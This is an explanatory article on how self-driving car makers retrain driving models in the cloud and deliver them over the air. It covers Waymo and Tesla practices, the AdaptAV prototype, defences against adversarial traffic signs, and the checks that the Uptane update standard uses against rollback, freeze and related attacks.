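# Trust in machine-learning model updates for vehicles: cloud training, signed distribution and what happens when they fail

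## What happens when a car's driving model is retrained and replaced?

Self-driving cars, and many that only assist a driver, rely on machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by an engineer. A driving model takes in camera images, and in some cars lidar and radar readings, and outputs either the positions of pedestrians and other vehicles or a path for the car to follow. Manufacturers replace these models repeatedly during a car's life. In a process called the retraining loop, vehicles record situations on the road, a data centre trains a new model on the recordings, and the manufacturer sends the new model to the vehicles over a wireless network.

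*Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) already treated it as normal for the cloud to train and verify driving models, then upgrade them in cars remotely. The fleets receiving these updates are now large. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page refers to a fleet of millions. One download can change how all of a company's cars drive, so safety depends on the often unstated assumption that the training cloud can be trusted and that nobody can corrupt the update channel, meaning everything between the finished model and the running vehicle.

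### Models, weights and updates

A model has a fixed structure and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. A training program feeds the model an example, such as a street image, compares the output with the right answer (the label), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It usually goes through the whole collection of examples many times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. Even a small object detector has about three million weights. Reviewers can read ordinary program code, though reviewing it is hard, but nobody can tell from a list of weights how the model will treat a cyclist at dusk. Engineers have to run the model to find out.

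The weights run on one or more of the car's electronic control units (ECUs). A modern car has dozens of these computers, which control the brakes, steering, airbags and other systems. An over-the-air update is software or data that a manufacturer sends to the vehicle over a wireless network and that the vehicle installs without a workshop visit. Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025), in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*, argue that self-driving fleets need such updates, and that many small ones are safer than a few big ones because engineers can isolate a fault more easily when little has changed.

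New weights usually affect other parts of the driving software. Bhattacharjee and Shi give the example of a new pedestrian classifier that changes the timing of messages to the planning software and so, indirectly, the car's path. Where one network perceives the scene and a second decides how to drive, the second has learned to work with the first's internal signals, so even a better perception network can send it signals it was never trained on. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) compares three repairs: retraining everything downstream from scratch, adjusting the existing downstream weights, and inserting a small connecting layer while the rest stays frozen. In its hardest case, with perception trained on real streets and a driving policy running in a simulator, the first two brought only marginal gains. Bhattacharjee and Shi therefore want manufacturers to ship the weights, the processing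 steps around them and the sensor calibrations as a single signed package.

### Hashes, signatures and encrypted connections

Signing an update requires two tools, a hash function and a key pair. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and with a sound hash function, finding a second file with the same fingerprint would take an impractical amount of computing. A key pair is two mathematically linked numbers. The manufacturer keeps the secret key *sk*, and every car carries the public key *pk*.

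To sign an update *m*, the manufacturer computes its hash *H(m)* and combines it with the secret key:

σ = Sign(*sk*, *H(m)*)

The result σ is the digital signature, and it travels with the file. The car computes the hash of whatever file it received and runs the check:

Verify(*pk*, *H(m)*, σ) = true or false

If anyone alters the file on the way, the car computes a different hash from the one the manufacturer signed, and the check fails. An attacker without the secret key *sk* cannot make a new signature σ that passes. A successful check shows that someone holding the key approved exactly these bytes, but not whether the car will drive well with the new weights.

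Cars also download updates over an encrypted connection, normally using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web browsing. TLS keeps anyone along the route from reading the traffic or altering it unnoticed, and a certificate lets the car confirm which server it has reached. But TLS protects the file only in transit, so if an intruder has swapped the file on the server, TLS will deliver the swapped file intact. A signature stays attached to the file wherever it is stored, and the manufacturer can create it on a machine separate from the download server. Bhattacharjee and Shi ask for both an encrypted connection and a signature.

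### From the road to the training set

Retraining starts with a choice about what to record. Under Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, a customer's car by default processes its outside camera images on board, but two kinds of clip, each up to 30 seconds long, can leave the car. The car captures a "Safety Event" clip after a collision or an airbag deployment and links it to the vehicle identification number. "Fleet Learning" clips, which are meant for training, need the owner's consent and are not linked to the owner or the car. This protects the owner, but it also leaves Tesla with no obvious way to find the car that a misleading clip came from.

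According to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, such clips are several megabytes each, and Tesla collects them only in particular scenarios. The company sets fewer limits on collection from its own cars. Under its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023), marked test cars record their surroundings whenever they are in use and send the video to Tesla's servers. Under its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, Tesla collects outside-camera data by default on invitation-only early rides.

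Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, as reported by the news site Teslarati. That is about 4.4 million hours, or roughly an hour a day from each of several million cars. The figure therefore most likely describes what the cars' cameras take in, and the uploaded clips can only be a small fraction of that.

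Somebody, or some program, has to pick the sliver. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, condense the usual criteria into a score for each recorded traffic scene *s*:

V(s) = w_r · R(s) + w_u · U(s | θ) + w_d · D(s | D_train)

*R* measures how dangerous the scene was, *U* how unsure the current model (with weights θ) is about it, and *D* how far it lies from the existing training data; the three factors *w* set their relative importance. A scene's score changes with every retraining, since the new model may easily handle a scene that the old one could not. Xu and colleagues also want developers to keep a version tree that links each model to its training data, so that they can trace a sudden drop in performance to particular scenes. The score favours rare and unusual scenes, which is sensible because another thousand hours of empty motorway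 would add little, but it also gives a few odd recordings a good deal of influence over the next model.

The chosen scenes then need labels. Human annotators mark objects and their movements precisely, but they are too expensive to use for most of the data. Existing models can label scenes automatically, though Xu and colleagues warn that this introduces noise and labels that drift out of step with the video. They recommend human annotators for rare and dangerous scenes and automatic labelling for the rest. Some driving models learn by imitating people, so the human driver's actions can serve as the labels. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, which the company prepared to support European approval of its driver-assistance system FSD (Supervised), describes a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving.

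### Training, distillation and testing

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, published in December 2025, gave the fullest public account of a commercial retraining loop. Waymo adapts one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, into three "teachers": a Driver that plans the vehicle's actions, a Simulator that generates traffic, and a Critic that judges driving. The teachers are too large to run in a car, or in the cloud across hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo trains a smaller "student" to reproduce the output of each, a technique known as distillation. Only the student Driver goes into the vehicle, where a separate validation layer checks the paths it proposes.

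Two cycles then improve the Driver. In the inner loop, which runs entirely in simulation, the Driver acts, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts (reinforcement learning). The outer loop starts with the fleet's logs from the road. The Critic flags poor driving in them, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. Waymo then tests the revised Driver with the Simulator and the Critic, and deploys it only after finding no unreasonable risk under its safety framework. Waymo's August 2026 post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the same cycle with automatic labelling, exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and tens of billions of simulated miles a week.

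In that post, Waymo presents the Critic as the safeguard against a Driver that evaluates its own driving. The Critic does provide a safeguard, but it is not fully separate from the Driver, because the Driver, Simulator and Critic all descend from the same foundation model. A blind spot in that model could carry over to both the Driver and the Critic. The safety framework also uses several evaluation methods and human judgement, which should reduce that risk, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

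Tesla writes that a full build of its self-driving software involves 48 networks and takes 70,000 hours to train on graphics processors, or eight years on a single one. This often-cited figure is old. InsideEVs' *What's Behind Tesla's Neural Network For Autopilot And Self-Driving?* quoted nearly the same sentence from Tesla's website when the fleet had just under one million cars, and the company's recent documents describe a differently built system with one neural network at its core.

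Testing before release usually runs through several stages. Bhattacharjee and Shi describe a sequence in which engineers first check the code, then replay recorded sensor data through the new software and compare its output with the old software's, then run millions of simulated scenes. The new model then runs in real cars in shadow mode, where it computes decisions that the car does not carry out. Tesla also reports road tests on its dashboard: more than 793,000 miles by its engineering fleet in eight European countries, with no collision that the company attributed to the system, and over 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six cities, with an overall pass rate above 99%. These results are weaker evidence about a retrained model than about the model tested, because they apply to the new model only as far as the two behave alike.

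### Release and installation

After signing the package, a careful operator uses a staged rollout, sending the update to a small group of vehicles first and widening the release only if it finds nothing unusual in their data. Each car writes the new version to a spare storage area while the old one keeps running, checks the new version, and switches to it once parked. If something fails, the car switches back to the old version.

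*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, gives the dates of one such release. Waymo's vehicles had been passing stopped school buses. The company validated a software fix and deployed it in increments to all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It didn't decide on a formal recall until 2 December, after the cars had received the fix. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a year later NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had failed, and that most of the violations under investigation came after the date on which Waymo had reported the fix as deployed.

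Something similar happened with construction zones. Waymo's 2026 update improved the cars' recognition of freeway construction zones and slowed them nearby, and the company began to return to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). By Rivers's account, its cars were involved in eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, and Waymo took them off the freeways again. In both cases the cars got the software Waymo intended, and nothing suggests that the update channel failed.

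The last step looks simpler for the owner of a private car. According to the *Software Updates* chapter of Tesla's Model 3 manual, the car usually downloads the package over Wi-Fi and then must stay in park for about half an hour, sometimes longer, while installing it. Owners can ask to receive updates early or late, but Tesla decides how, when and where each one goes out. Owners cannot return to an earlier version.

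In these accounts of their retraining loops, neither Waymo nor Tesla says how large the models now in its cars are, how often the weights change, what score a new model must reach before release, how the company signs it, or who holds the keys. Some of this secrecy is ordinary commercial caution, but it means that anyone who wants to follow a retraining loop from end to end, with numbers, has to turn to a research prototype.

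### AdaptAV, a loop with its numbers

*AdaptAV* (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop, built at North Carolina State University. The vehicle runs a small object detector, SSD-MobileNet, with 3.2 million weights in a 27.6 MB file. The cloud runs a larger detector, Faster R-CNN, with 41 million weights in 162 MB, which the team calls the oracle. On the vehicle's computer, the small model needs about 5 milliseconds per image and the oracle 130, which is too slow for driving.

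The oracle is also the better detector. The team scored both models by average precision, a measure from 0 to 100% that rises when a detector finds more of the real objects and raises fewer false alarms. After training on the same 35,712 images from Waymo's public dataset, the oracle averaged 52% over four kinds of object and the small model 23%; for people the scores were 45% and 17%. The central idea is to treat the oracle's output as the truth. The car uploads its video, the oracle labels it, and the cloud retrains the small model on those labels and sends the new weights back to the car. No human checks the labels. An oracle that scores 45% on people misses or misplaces many of them, and the small model will learn those mistakes.

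The first obstacle was bandwidth, since one full-HD camera at 30 frames a second produces about 1.4 gigabits of raw data per second. Standard video compression shrank a 286 GB test set to 4.2 GB. The second obstacle was repetition. An hour of driving yields 108,000 nearly identical frames, and a model trained on all of them starts to memorise them. The team tried keeping every *n*-th frame, keeping the frame with the most objects in each interval, and keeping frames in which an object appears or disappears. The last method worked best overall but needs extra computation to track objects.

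For the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues switched to BDD100K, a driving dataset new to both models. They divided its training images into four retraining windows of about 9,000 images each, as if a car had collected them in turn, and updated the detector after every window. Before retraining, the detector's average precision for cars on the new data was 0.6%. It rose sharply after one epoch and ended at nearly 60%.

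The gain is striking but probably overstates the benefit of retraining. The same detector had scored 49% for cars on Waymo's images, then fell to almost nothing on the new ones, and one pass through the new data mostly fixed the problem. This suggests that part of the trouble was unfamiliar-looking pictures rather than unfamiliar traffic. The team also did not test whether the retrained detector could still handle the Waymo images it started from. The experiment does show that retraining can be quick. Ten epochs of training on one window took 178 seconds on a rented cloud machine, compared with 422 on the laboratory's workstation.

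The team then ran the loop on a real vehicle, a shuttle about three feet by six. It sent some 14,000 frames to Google's cloud, and the detector's error on held-out images fell over four retrainings. The old and new models could run side by side during the changeover, which added less than a millisecond per image.

The paper's security measures all concern the video. TLS protects it on the way to the cloud, and encryption protects it in storage. The paper also mentions the option of confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the cloud provider cannot read it. It describes no signature on the model returned to the shuttle, and no test that a retrained model must pass before it replaces the old one. These omissions are forgivable in a prototype built to study accuracy, but an intruder who controlled the cloud account could send the shuttle any weights, and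 nothing in the published design would make the shuttle refuse them.

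## What must be true before a downloaded model can be trusted?

With a signature check, the AdaptAV shuttle could have refused weights from a stranger, but it would still have accepted weights that an intruder had altered on the training machine before the team signed them. Trust in a downloaded model therefore depends on at least seven separate claims, and different people could make each of them false.

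### Seven claims behind one assumption

| What must be true | Who could make it false | Does a signature help? |
|---|---|---|
| The training data are honest | Anyone who can stage a scene for the cameras, tamper with a car that uploads, or change labels | No. The manufacturer signs whatever model the data produced |
| The training code and cloud are uncorrupted | An intruder, an employee, the cloud provider, a supplier of software libraries | Not a signature on the finished model. Signed records of each training step can help |
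| The model tested is the model signed | Anyone with access between test and signing, or an engineer who picks the wrong file | Only if the testers record the file's hash and the signer compares it |
| The signing keys are secret and the algorithm is sound | A thief, an employee with access, a mathematician who breaks the algorithm | No. Every signature depends on this claim |
| The servers offer the current version | An intruder on the server, or anyone who controls the network | Not by itself, since an old file keeps its valid signature. Signed version numbers and expiry dates help |
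| The car checks correctly | A programmer who makes a mistake, or malware on the ECU that does the checking | No. The signature is useless if the car skips or botches the check |
| The model running is the one the car checked | Malware on the car, or someone with tools and physical access | Only if the car checks again when it loads the model |

A signature protects the file only between the signing machine and the car, and most of the table lies before or after that journey.

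*Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that developers may collect training images from untrusted sources, including the Internet. In its experiments, small changes to training images of traffic signs, chosen so that a network would learn little of use from them, significantly reduced the network's accuracy. A manufacturer could sign such a network, and every car would accept it. Testing would probably expose such a large drop, so attacks that leave ordinary accuracy intact are more worrying.

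The signed model can also differ from the tested one without any attacker. Engineers often convert a trained network to lower-precision numbers so it runs faster on the car's chip. If they run their simulations before the conversion, they have tested a different file from the one they ship.

Because all seven claims must hold together, strengthening one of them may achieve little. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 99% chance of holding for a given release, independently of the others. The chance that all seven hold is then 0.99⁷, or about 93%, so at least one claim would fail in roughly one release in fifteen. Perfect keys and a perfect algorithm would raise the 93% only to 94%. Real failures are not independent, since an intruder on the release server might break several claims at once, but the example still shows why a stronger signature algorithm does little to resolve doubts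 about the training cloud.

And a car may drive badly even when all seven claims hold, as Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests.

### How designers state the assumption

*Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification* (2025) explicitly assumes "one trusted server and numerous vehicles". In federated learning, each car trains the model a little on its own recordings and uploads the changed weights instead of the video. A server then combines the changes into a new model for all the cars. The design includes precautions against misbehaving cars but gives the cars no comparable protection against the server. Each car needs credentials to take part, the operator can evict one that misbehaves, and the server chooses which cars contribute so that attackers cannot dominate the training.

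*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) covers the model's return to the cars in more detail. It describes a system for spotting attacks on the radio messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment. The cloud combines updates from the fleet, signs the new detection weights with the operator's key and sends them to every car, which verifies the signature before installing them. According to the paper, neither one compromised vehicle nor a small coalition can corrupt the shared model through this pipeline. But someone who controls the machine that combines the updates could corrupt the model without compromising any vehicles. The cars also verify the weights with the same certificate system that authenticates the radio messages, so a failure in that system could let in both false messages and a false detector.

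Other designs leave security to a supplier. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, rely largely on the cloud platform to secure the uploaded video.

Uptane, an open standard for securing vehicle updates, is much more explicit about its limits. Version 2.1.0 assumes that an attacker can intercept and change network traffic and can take over either of the system's two servers, but not both, and use the keys stored there. The standard also lists "state-of-the-art secure servers" among its preconditions. It excludes several threats from its scope, including malware inside a trusted package and compromise of the build system, the version control system or the packaging process. For these, it refers manufacturers to complementary tools such as in-toto, which records the steps used to make a piece of software.

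Uptane's exclusions are reasonable for a delivery standard, but they matter more for a driving model than for ordinary software. The training run is the model's build process, so Uptane does not cover a doctored training script or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the model's input.

The condition that an attacker cannot control both servers also needs scrutiny. *ScalOTA* (2023), another vehicle update design, similarly assumes that an attacker can compromise ECUs and the network but not two particular servers at the same time. Whether this is realistic depends on how the company runs the servers. If the same administrators log in to both with the same accounts, one stolen password may be enough to compromise both.

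Some researchers do not assume that the network or the cloud can be trusted. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) deals with connected devices that owners add to a car after buying it. It argues that designers of these devices cannot rely on something to remain trustworthy merely because it is inside a protected network, and that update channels are especially sensitive because they can change what a device does in future. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) places an attacker inside the cloud. In its test-bed, a vehicle streams camera images to a server whose neural networks detect signs, vehicles and lanes. The attacker knows the networks' internals and alters the images on the server, while a second attacker delays and drops network traffic between the vehicle and the server. The results do not carry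 over directly to downloaded models, because the test-bed's cloud processes images live, but the experiment shows that researchers can study the effects of a compromised cloud.

### Defences that replace the model after deployment

The assumption matters most in a line of research that treats frequent replacement of the model as a defence in itself. The threat is the adversarial example, an input with small, deliberate changes that make a model give the wrong answer. If a classifier *f* correctly labels an image *x* as *y*, the attacker looks for a small change δ such that

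f(x + δ) ≠ y

Researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab showed in 2019 that a physical change to the road, a few small stickers, could make Tesla's Autopilot steer towards the opposite lane.

A moving target defence keeps changing the system so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. *MTDeep* (2017), an early proposal of this kind for neural networks, picks one of a handful of different networks to classify each image. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, objected that an attacker might well find one image that fools all of the networks. They also pointed out that manufacturers normally install the same model in every car, so an attacker can buy one car, extract its model and prepare stickers that fool all the others.

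In their design, the car makes several variants of the factory model whenever its computer is idle, adding random changes to the weights and retraining each one. On the road, the variants vote on what a sign is, and strong disagreement signals an attack. Adversarial images built against the factory model fooled a single variant between 7% and 17% of the time. *DeepMTD* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2021), the longer journal version, gave a wider range of 7% to 52%, which explains why the defence needs many variants.

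The team kept the retraining away from the cloud partly because someone might eavesdrop on the models or tamper with them as they crossed the Internet. Retraining on the car reduces that risk, but the car has to store a large training set, and retraining 20 models takes 45 minutes on an embedded computer. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, the car would ask a human to classify one clean sign in every 25. The manufacturer also loses the chance to test the weights that actually run. It can set a minimum accuracy that each new model must reach on the car, but no engineer will have tested that particular model on millions of simulated scenes, and no signature covers it. The factory model still comes from the manufacturer, and a fault planted in it could survive the retraining because the variants start close to the factory model.

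*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) removed most of the delay by training a second network, the generator, to turn random numbers into the weights of traffic-sign classifiers. It can produce 100 classifiers in about 10 milliseconds, so the car can use a new set for every camera frame. At a false-alarm rate of about 2%, the system withstood between 88% and 98% of adversarial images, depending on the attack. This version also restores some central testing. In a sample of 100,000 generated classifiers, accuracy ranged from 94.6% to 96.9%, compared with 96.6% for a conventionally trained one. But because every classifier now comes from the generator, an attacker who corrupts it corrupts them all. The paper excludes attackers who are already inside the system, reasonably assuming that they would attack the car directly instead of using stickers.

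*EI-MTD* (2020), a defence for small computing devices in general, trains models in the cloud instead of on board. A large model in a data centre trains several smaller ones by distillation and, according to *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022), the device then switches between them. The device avoids the heavy computing, and developers can test every model before it leaves the data centre. But the defence relies on a trustworthy cloud and an intact download, and on-board retraining was meant to avoid relying on either.

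Another option is to give every car a different model from the start. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, consider a malicious customer who probes one car, perhaps 10,000 times, to find a road sign that will fool another. If the copies are identical, a sign that fools one always fools the other. Training each copy separately cut the success rate to 6.5% in one test on traffic signs, and rewriting the weights of a single trained model cut it to 0.5% without retraining. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *What's in the box?!*, trained a set of models together so that attacks on one rarely work on another. Zhang and colleagues point out that the computation this joint training needs grows with the square of the number of models, and the experiments with it stopped at six. In a fleet that used six models, an attacker's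 car would have the same model as one car in six. Both proposals assume that the seller or operator, who makes every copy, is honest.

Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025), in *Elytra*, would leave the main model in place and send it small patches. For a layer with a weight matrix *W*, a patch adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + AB

Engineers train only *A* and *B*, which cuts the number of trainable values by 99.7% and makes a fix up to 15 times faster than retraining. The patches improved accuracy on adversarial traffic signs by up to 24%. They would suit a manufacturer that needs to respond quickly to a new attack, but they must also be delivered to the car, and an attacker who could insert a patch would need to change very few values.

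The success rates probably overstate how well these defences work, because each team mostly tested its own design against attacks it had chosen. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) independently tested several moving target defences, and its new attack strategies raised the evasion rate by up to 50% over earlier ones. This result comes from malware detectors and may not hold for traffic-sign classifiers, but it is a reason for caution.

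These defences protect against someone who can read or probe the weights, but an attacker can change the weights through a corrupted update channel. In *Post-breach Recovery* (2022), for example, an operator whose model has been stolen from a server replaces it with a version that resists attacks built from the stolen one. This works if the intruder only copied the model, but if the intruder can still change what the server installs, the replacement is no safer than the original.

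### One corrupted release and a million cars

In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables many units that were supposed to fail separately. If an attacker needed an hour with each car to replace its model, a million cars would take 114 years of nonstop work, and the owners would have plenty of time to notice. An attacker who corrupts a release needs only one successful break-in, because the update system delivers the release to the whole fleet.

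The average number of affected cars can hide this difference. If each of a million cars independently has a one-in-a-million chance each year of running a corrupted model, an average of one car a year will run one, and the chance that more than ten will in the same year is about one in a hundred million. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance each year that a corrupted release reaches every car, the average is still one car a year, but all million cars are affected in the year it happens. A backup computer in the car does not help if it runs the same release.

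Road sticker attacks fall in between. The attacker has to study only one car, because the others share its weights, but the sticker affects only the cars that drive past it. A moving target defence reduces this shared weakness. It protects much less against corruption in the factory model or the generator, which still reaches every car.

Attackers have already used update systems to compromise ordinary computers. In *Deep Dive TUF*, a talk on a general framework for software updates, Cappos and Kuppusamy (2018) cited the Flame malware of 2012, which abused Windows Update, and NotPetya, which infected multinational companies in 2017. They assumed that an update server would eventually be compromised and argued that designers should concentrate on limiting the damage. Uptane's *Best Practices* warns that if cars share secret keys with a central server, a break-in at that server could force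 the manufacturer to change keys in every vehicle.

### When it is fair to assume a trusted cloud

A paper that assumes a trusted cloud can still be useful. Studying whether a server can filter out harmful contributions from cars, for example, makes sense only if the server is honest, because a dishonest one would ignore the filter. Researchers who tried to model every attacker at once would also struggle to tell which part of a defence had worked. A stated exclusion such as Uptane's helps a manufacturer see what else it has to secure.

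The assumption misleads when someone reads the result as a claim about a fleet on the road. A defence that stops 96% of doctored traffic signs in an experiment does not make a fleet 96% safer, because attackers can choose another route, and the route through the cloud is the one that reaches every car. Exclusions can also leave gaps. If a training paper leaves delivery to the update system and an update standard leaves training to other tools, a manufacturer could adopt both and still have nobody checking that the model it signed was the model it tested. *Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* notes that the same attacker may interfere with both updates and training contributions, so designers need to consider the two together.

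The assumption seems acceptable in research that states it and limits its conclusions to cases where it holds. A company that says its fleet is secure needs to meet a higher standard, with evidence for all seven claims. Outsiders don't have details of how Waymo and Tesla sign their models, so they cannot yet judge whether either company has that evidence.

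## How does a car check that an update is genuine and current?

Update standards deal mainly with two of the seven claims: that the servers offer the current version, and that the car checks updates correctly. An encrypted connection and a single signature are not enough to establish either. An old file keeps its valid signature, so a car that checks only the signature will accept an old model with a known fault. A signature also cannot show that a newer file exists, or that the signed file works with the software on a neighbouring ECU.

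Encryption does not protect updates from an intruder on the download server or the car's internal network, and server break-ins are common. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the design, lists 17 organisations and projects whose software repositories attackers had compromised, including Microsoft, Adobe and GitHub.

### Attacks that use genuine files

In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the car a properly signed update that it already has, so the car gets no sign that a newer one exists. If the manufacturer has just fixed a model that failed to detect stopped school buses, the car keeps running the faulty version. A rollback attack makes the car replace its current version with an older one that has known faults.

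A mix-and-match attack makes the car install files that are each genuine but do not work together, such as new perception weights and old planning software. Kuppusamy and colleagues use this name only when the attacker has stolen signing keys and can combine versions freely. An attacker without keys may still be able to give one ECU this month's files and another last month's, which they call a mixed-bundles attack.

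In an endless-data attack, the car requests a file and receives an endless stream of data, which fills the ECU's storage and may crash it. The worst case is an arbitrary-software attack, in which an ECU installs and runs whatever the attacker has written, including a driving model with weights the attacker chose.

An attacker can also block the car's requests or slow the download almost to a stop, and signatures cannot prevent either. Under the Uptane standard, ECUs monitor their download speed and should alert the manufacturer when it falls too low, but the standard does not guarantee that an update will arrive.

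### Four roles and three conditions

The Update Framework (TUF) is a general design for protecting software repositories, and Uptane builds on it. TUF adds metadata to the files, meaning small signed statements about them, and divides the signing among four roles with separate keys:

- Root lists the public keys of all four roles, including its own, and replaces them when necessary.
- Targets lists the files, with the name, size and hash of each.
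- Snapshot lists the current version number of every Targets file in the repository.
- Timestamp gives the version number and hash of the latest Snapshot file, so that a car can find out cheaply whether anything has changed.

A repository may have several Targets files because a manufacturer can let suppliers sign their own software, as when the brake controller's supplier signs the brake software. The Snapshot file prevents an attacker from combining one supplier's new Targets file with another's old one.

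Every metadata file has a version number *v* and an expiry time. Before a car accepts a new metadata file, three conditions must hold:

number of valid signatures ≥ k (stops forged metadata)

v_new ≥ v_old (stops rollbacks)

current time < expiry time (limits freezes)

The threshold *k* is the number of different keys that must sign for a role. Uptane's *Best Practices* gives the example of requiring five of eight administrators to sign for Root, so that one stolen key is not enough to do so. Dividing the roles also lets the manufacturer keep its most powerful keys offline, on devices that the repository cannot reach, while an automated process signs the short-lived files.

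The rule about version numbers also creates a weakness. An attacker who can briefly sign metadata can raise the version numbers so high that the car then rejects every genuine file as a rollback. The Update Framework calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover from it, the car deletes its stored Timestamp and Snapshot files when Root replaces the keys for either role, so it no longer compares new files with the old version numbers.

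### Why Uptane uses two servers

TUF's designers built it for phones, desktop computers and servers. Kuppusamy and colleagues first tried applying it to a car almost unchanged, and found that an attacker on the car's internal network could still make the car fail without stealing any keys. Many ECUs had no reliable clock, so they could not tell when metadata had expired. Some had room for only one copy of their software, so a stream of junk data from the attacker would overwrite the working version. The attacker could also show different metadata to different ECUs.

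Manufacturers also want to decide car by car what to install, since two cars of the same model may contain different ECUs. This requires a server that signs new instructions on demand, so its keys have to be online, where they are easier to steal. Uptane therefore lets that server choose among approved files but not approve new ones. It splits the approving and the choosing between two repositories, each with its own four roles.

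The Image repository holds the update files, all of which Uptane calls images. Its administrators sign the Targets metadata with offline keys, perhaps every two weeks or once a month, and every car receives the same metadata. The Director repository runs automatically. When a car requests updates, the Director uses a private database of vehicles and their ECUs to determine which files the car needs, then signs a Targets file for that car naming the ECU that should install each one. A car that does the full check accepts a file only if both repositories describe it in the same way.

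To choose the right updates, the Director needs a record of what the car already runs. Each ECU writes a signed version report with the name, length and hashes of its installed file, the latest time it could verify, any attack it has detected, and a nonce, a number meant to be used only once. One ECU gathers these reports into a vehicle version manifest, signs it and sends it to the Director. The manifest also shows when an update reached only some of the ECUs, whether because an attacker blocked the rest or because the car ran out of power.

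### Primary and Secondary ECUs

The ECU that sends the manifest, called the Primary, downloads metadata and files, checks them and passes them to the other ECUs, called Secondaries. Each Secondary does its own checks, because an attacker may have taken over the Primary or may be altering traffic inside the car.

Full verification means checking all four kinds of metadata from both repositories and comparing the two Targets files. Every Primary must do this, and Secondaries should if they can. A Secondary with a weak processor may use partial verification, which checks only the time and the Director's Targets file. However, anyone who has the Director's Targets key and access to the car's internal network can make such a Secondary install anything. Partial verification also provides no fully secure way to revoke a stolen key.

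Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend full verification for safety-critical ECUs. A computer that can run a neural network on live video can easily perform a few more signature checks, so there is little excuse for using partial verification on the ECU that holds the driving model.

Expiry checks depend on the ECU's clock. If the clock runs far ahead, the ECU will reject valid metadata, and if it has fallen behind, the ECU will accept expired metadata. In the 2016 design, each ECU sends a nonce to a time server, which signs the nonce together with the current time so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one. The current standard allows any demonstrably secure time source. *Best Practices* recommends the Network Time Protocol with its security extension and advises against GPS, because attackers often fake the civilian signal.

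### One perception model, check by check

Suppose a manufacturer releases version 42 of a perception model for its cars' camera ECU. The ECU is a Secondary that does full verification, and the file is 27.6 MB, the same size as the AdaptAV detector. Staff add the file to the Image repository and sign a Targets entry that lists its name, size, hash, hardware identifier and release counter. The release counter is 42 because it counts versions of the model, not the metadata. Staff first install the model on a few reserved test vehicles, then update the Director's database so that other cars receive it.

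A car with version 41 sends its manifest. The Director compares the manifest with its database, checks the signatures and times, and looks for nonces it has seen before. It finds that the camera ECU is out of date, considers which files depend on or conflict with each other, and signs instructions for this car. The car then makes these checks in order:

| What the car examines | What must be true | Attack this stops |
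|---|---|---|
| Current time | It comes from a secure source | Freeze, since expiry dates are useless without a clock |
| Director's Root | Enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys signed it; the version is one higher; it has not expired | Arbitrary software, rollback, freeze |
| Director's Timestamp | It is within a size limit, properly signed, no older than the last one and not expired | Endless data, arbitrary software, rollback, freeze |
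| Director's Snapshot | It matches the hash and version in Timestamp; no Targets file has disappeared or gone back a version; signature and expiry are valid | Mix-and-match, rollback, arbitrary software, freeze |
| Director's Targets | Its version matches Snapshot; signature and expiry are valid; each ECU named is in the car and appears only once | Mix-and-match, rollback, arbitrary software, freeze |
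| The Image repository's four files | They pass the same tests of signature, version and expiry, with different keys | The same attacks, when the intruder controls only the Director |
| The two Targets files side by side | Name, size, hash, hardware identifier and release counter agree; the counter has not gone down | Arbitrary software and rollback ordered by a corrupted Director |
| The model file | The download stays within the signed size; length and hash match | Endless data, arbitrary software |
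| The camera ECU's own checks | The metadata pass again; the hardware identifier is its own; counter, length and hash are right | Tampering inside the car, files made for other hardware |

If Timestamp shows that the Director's Snapshot hasn't changed, the car stops there because it has nothing to install. After a successful installation, the camera ECU writes a new version report, and the next manifest sent to the Director shows that the car has version 42.

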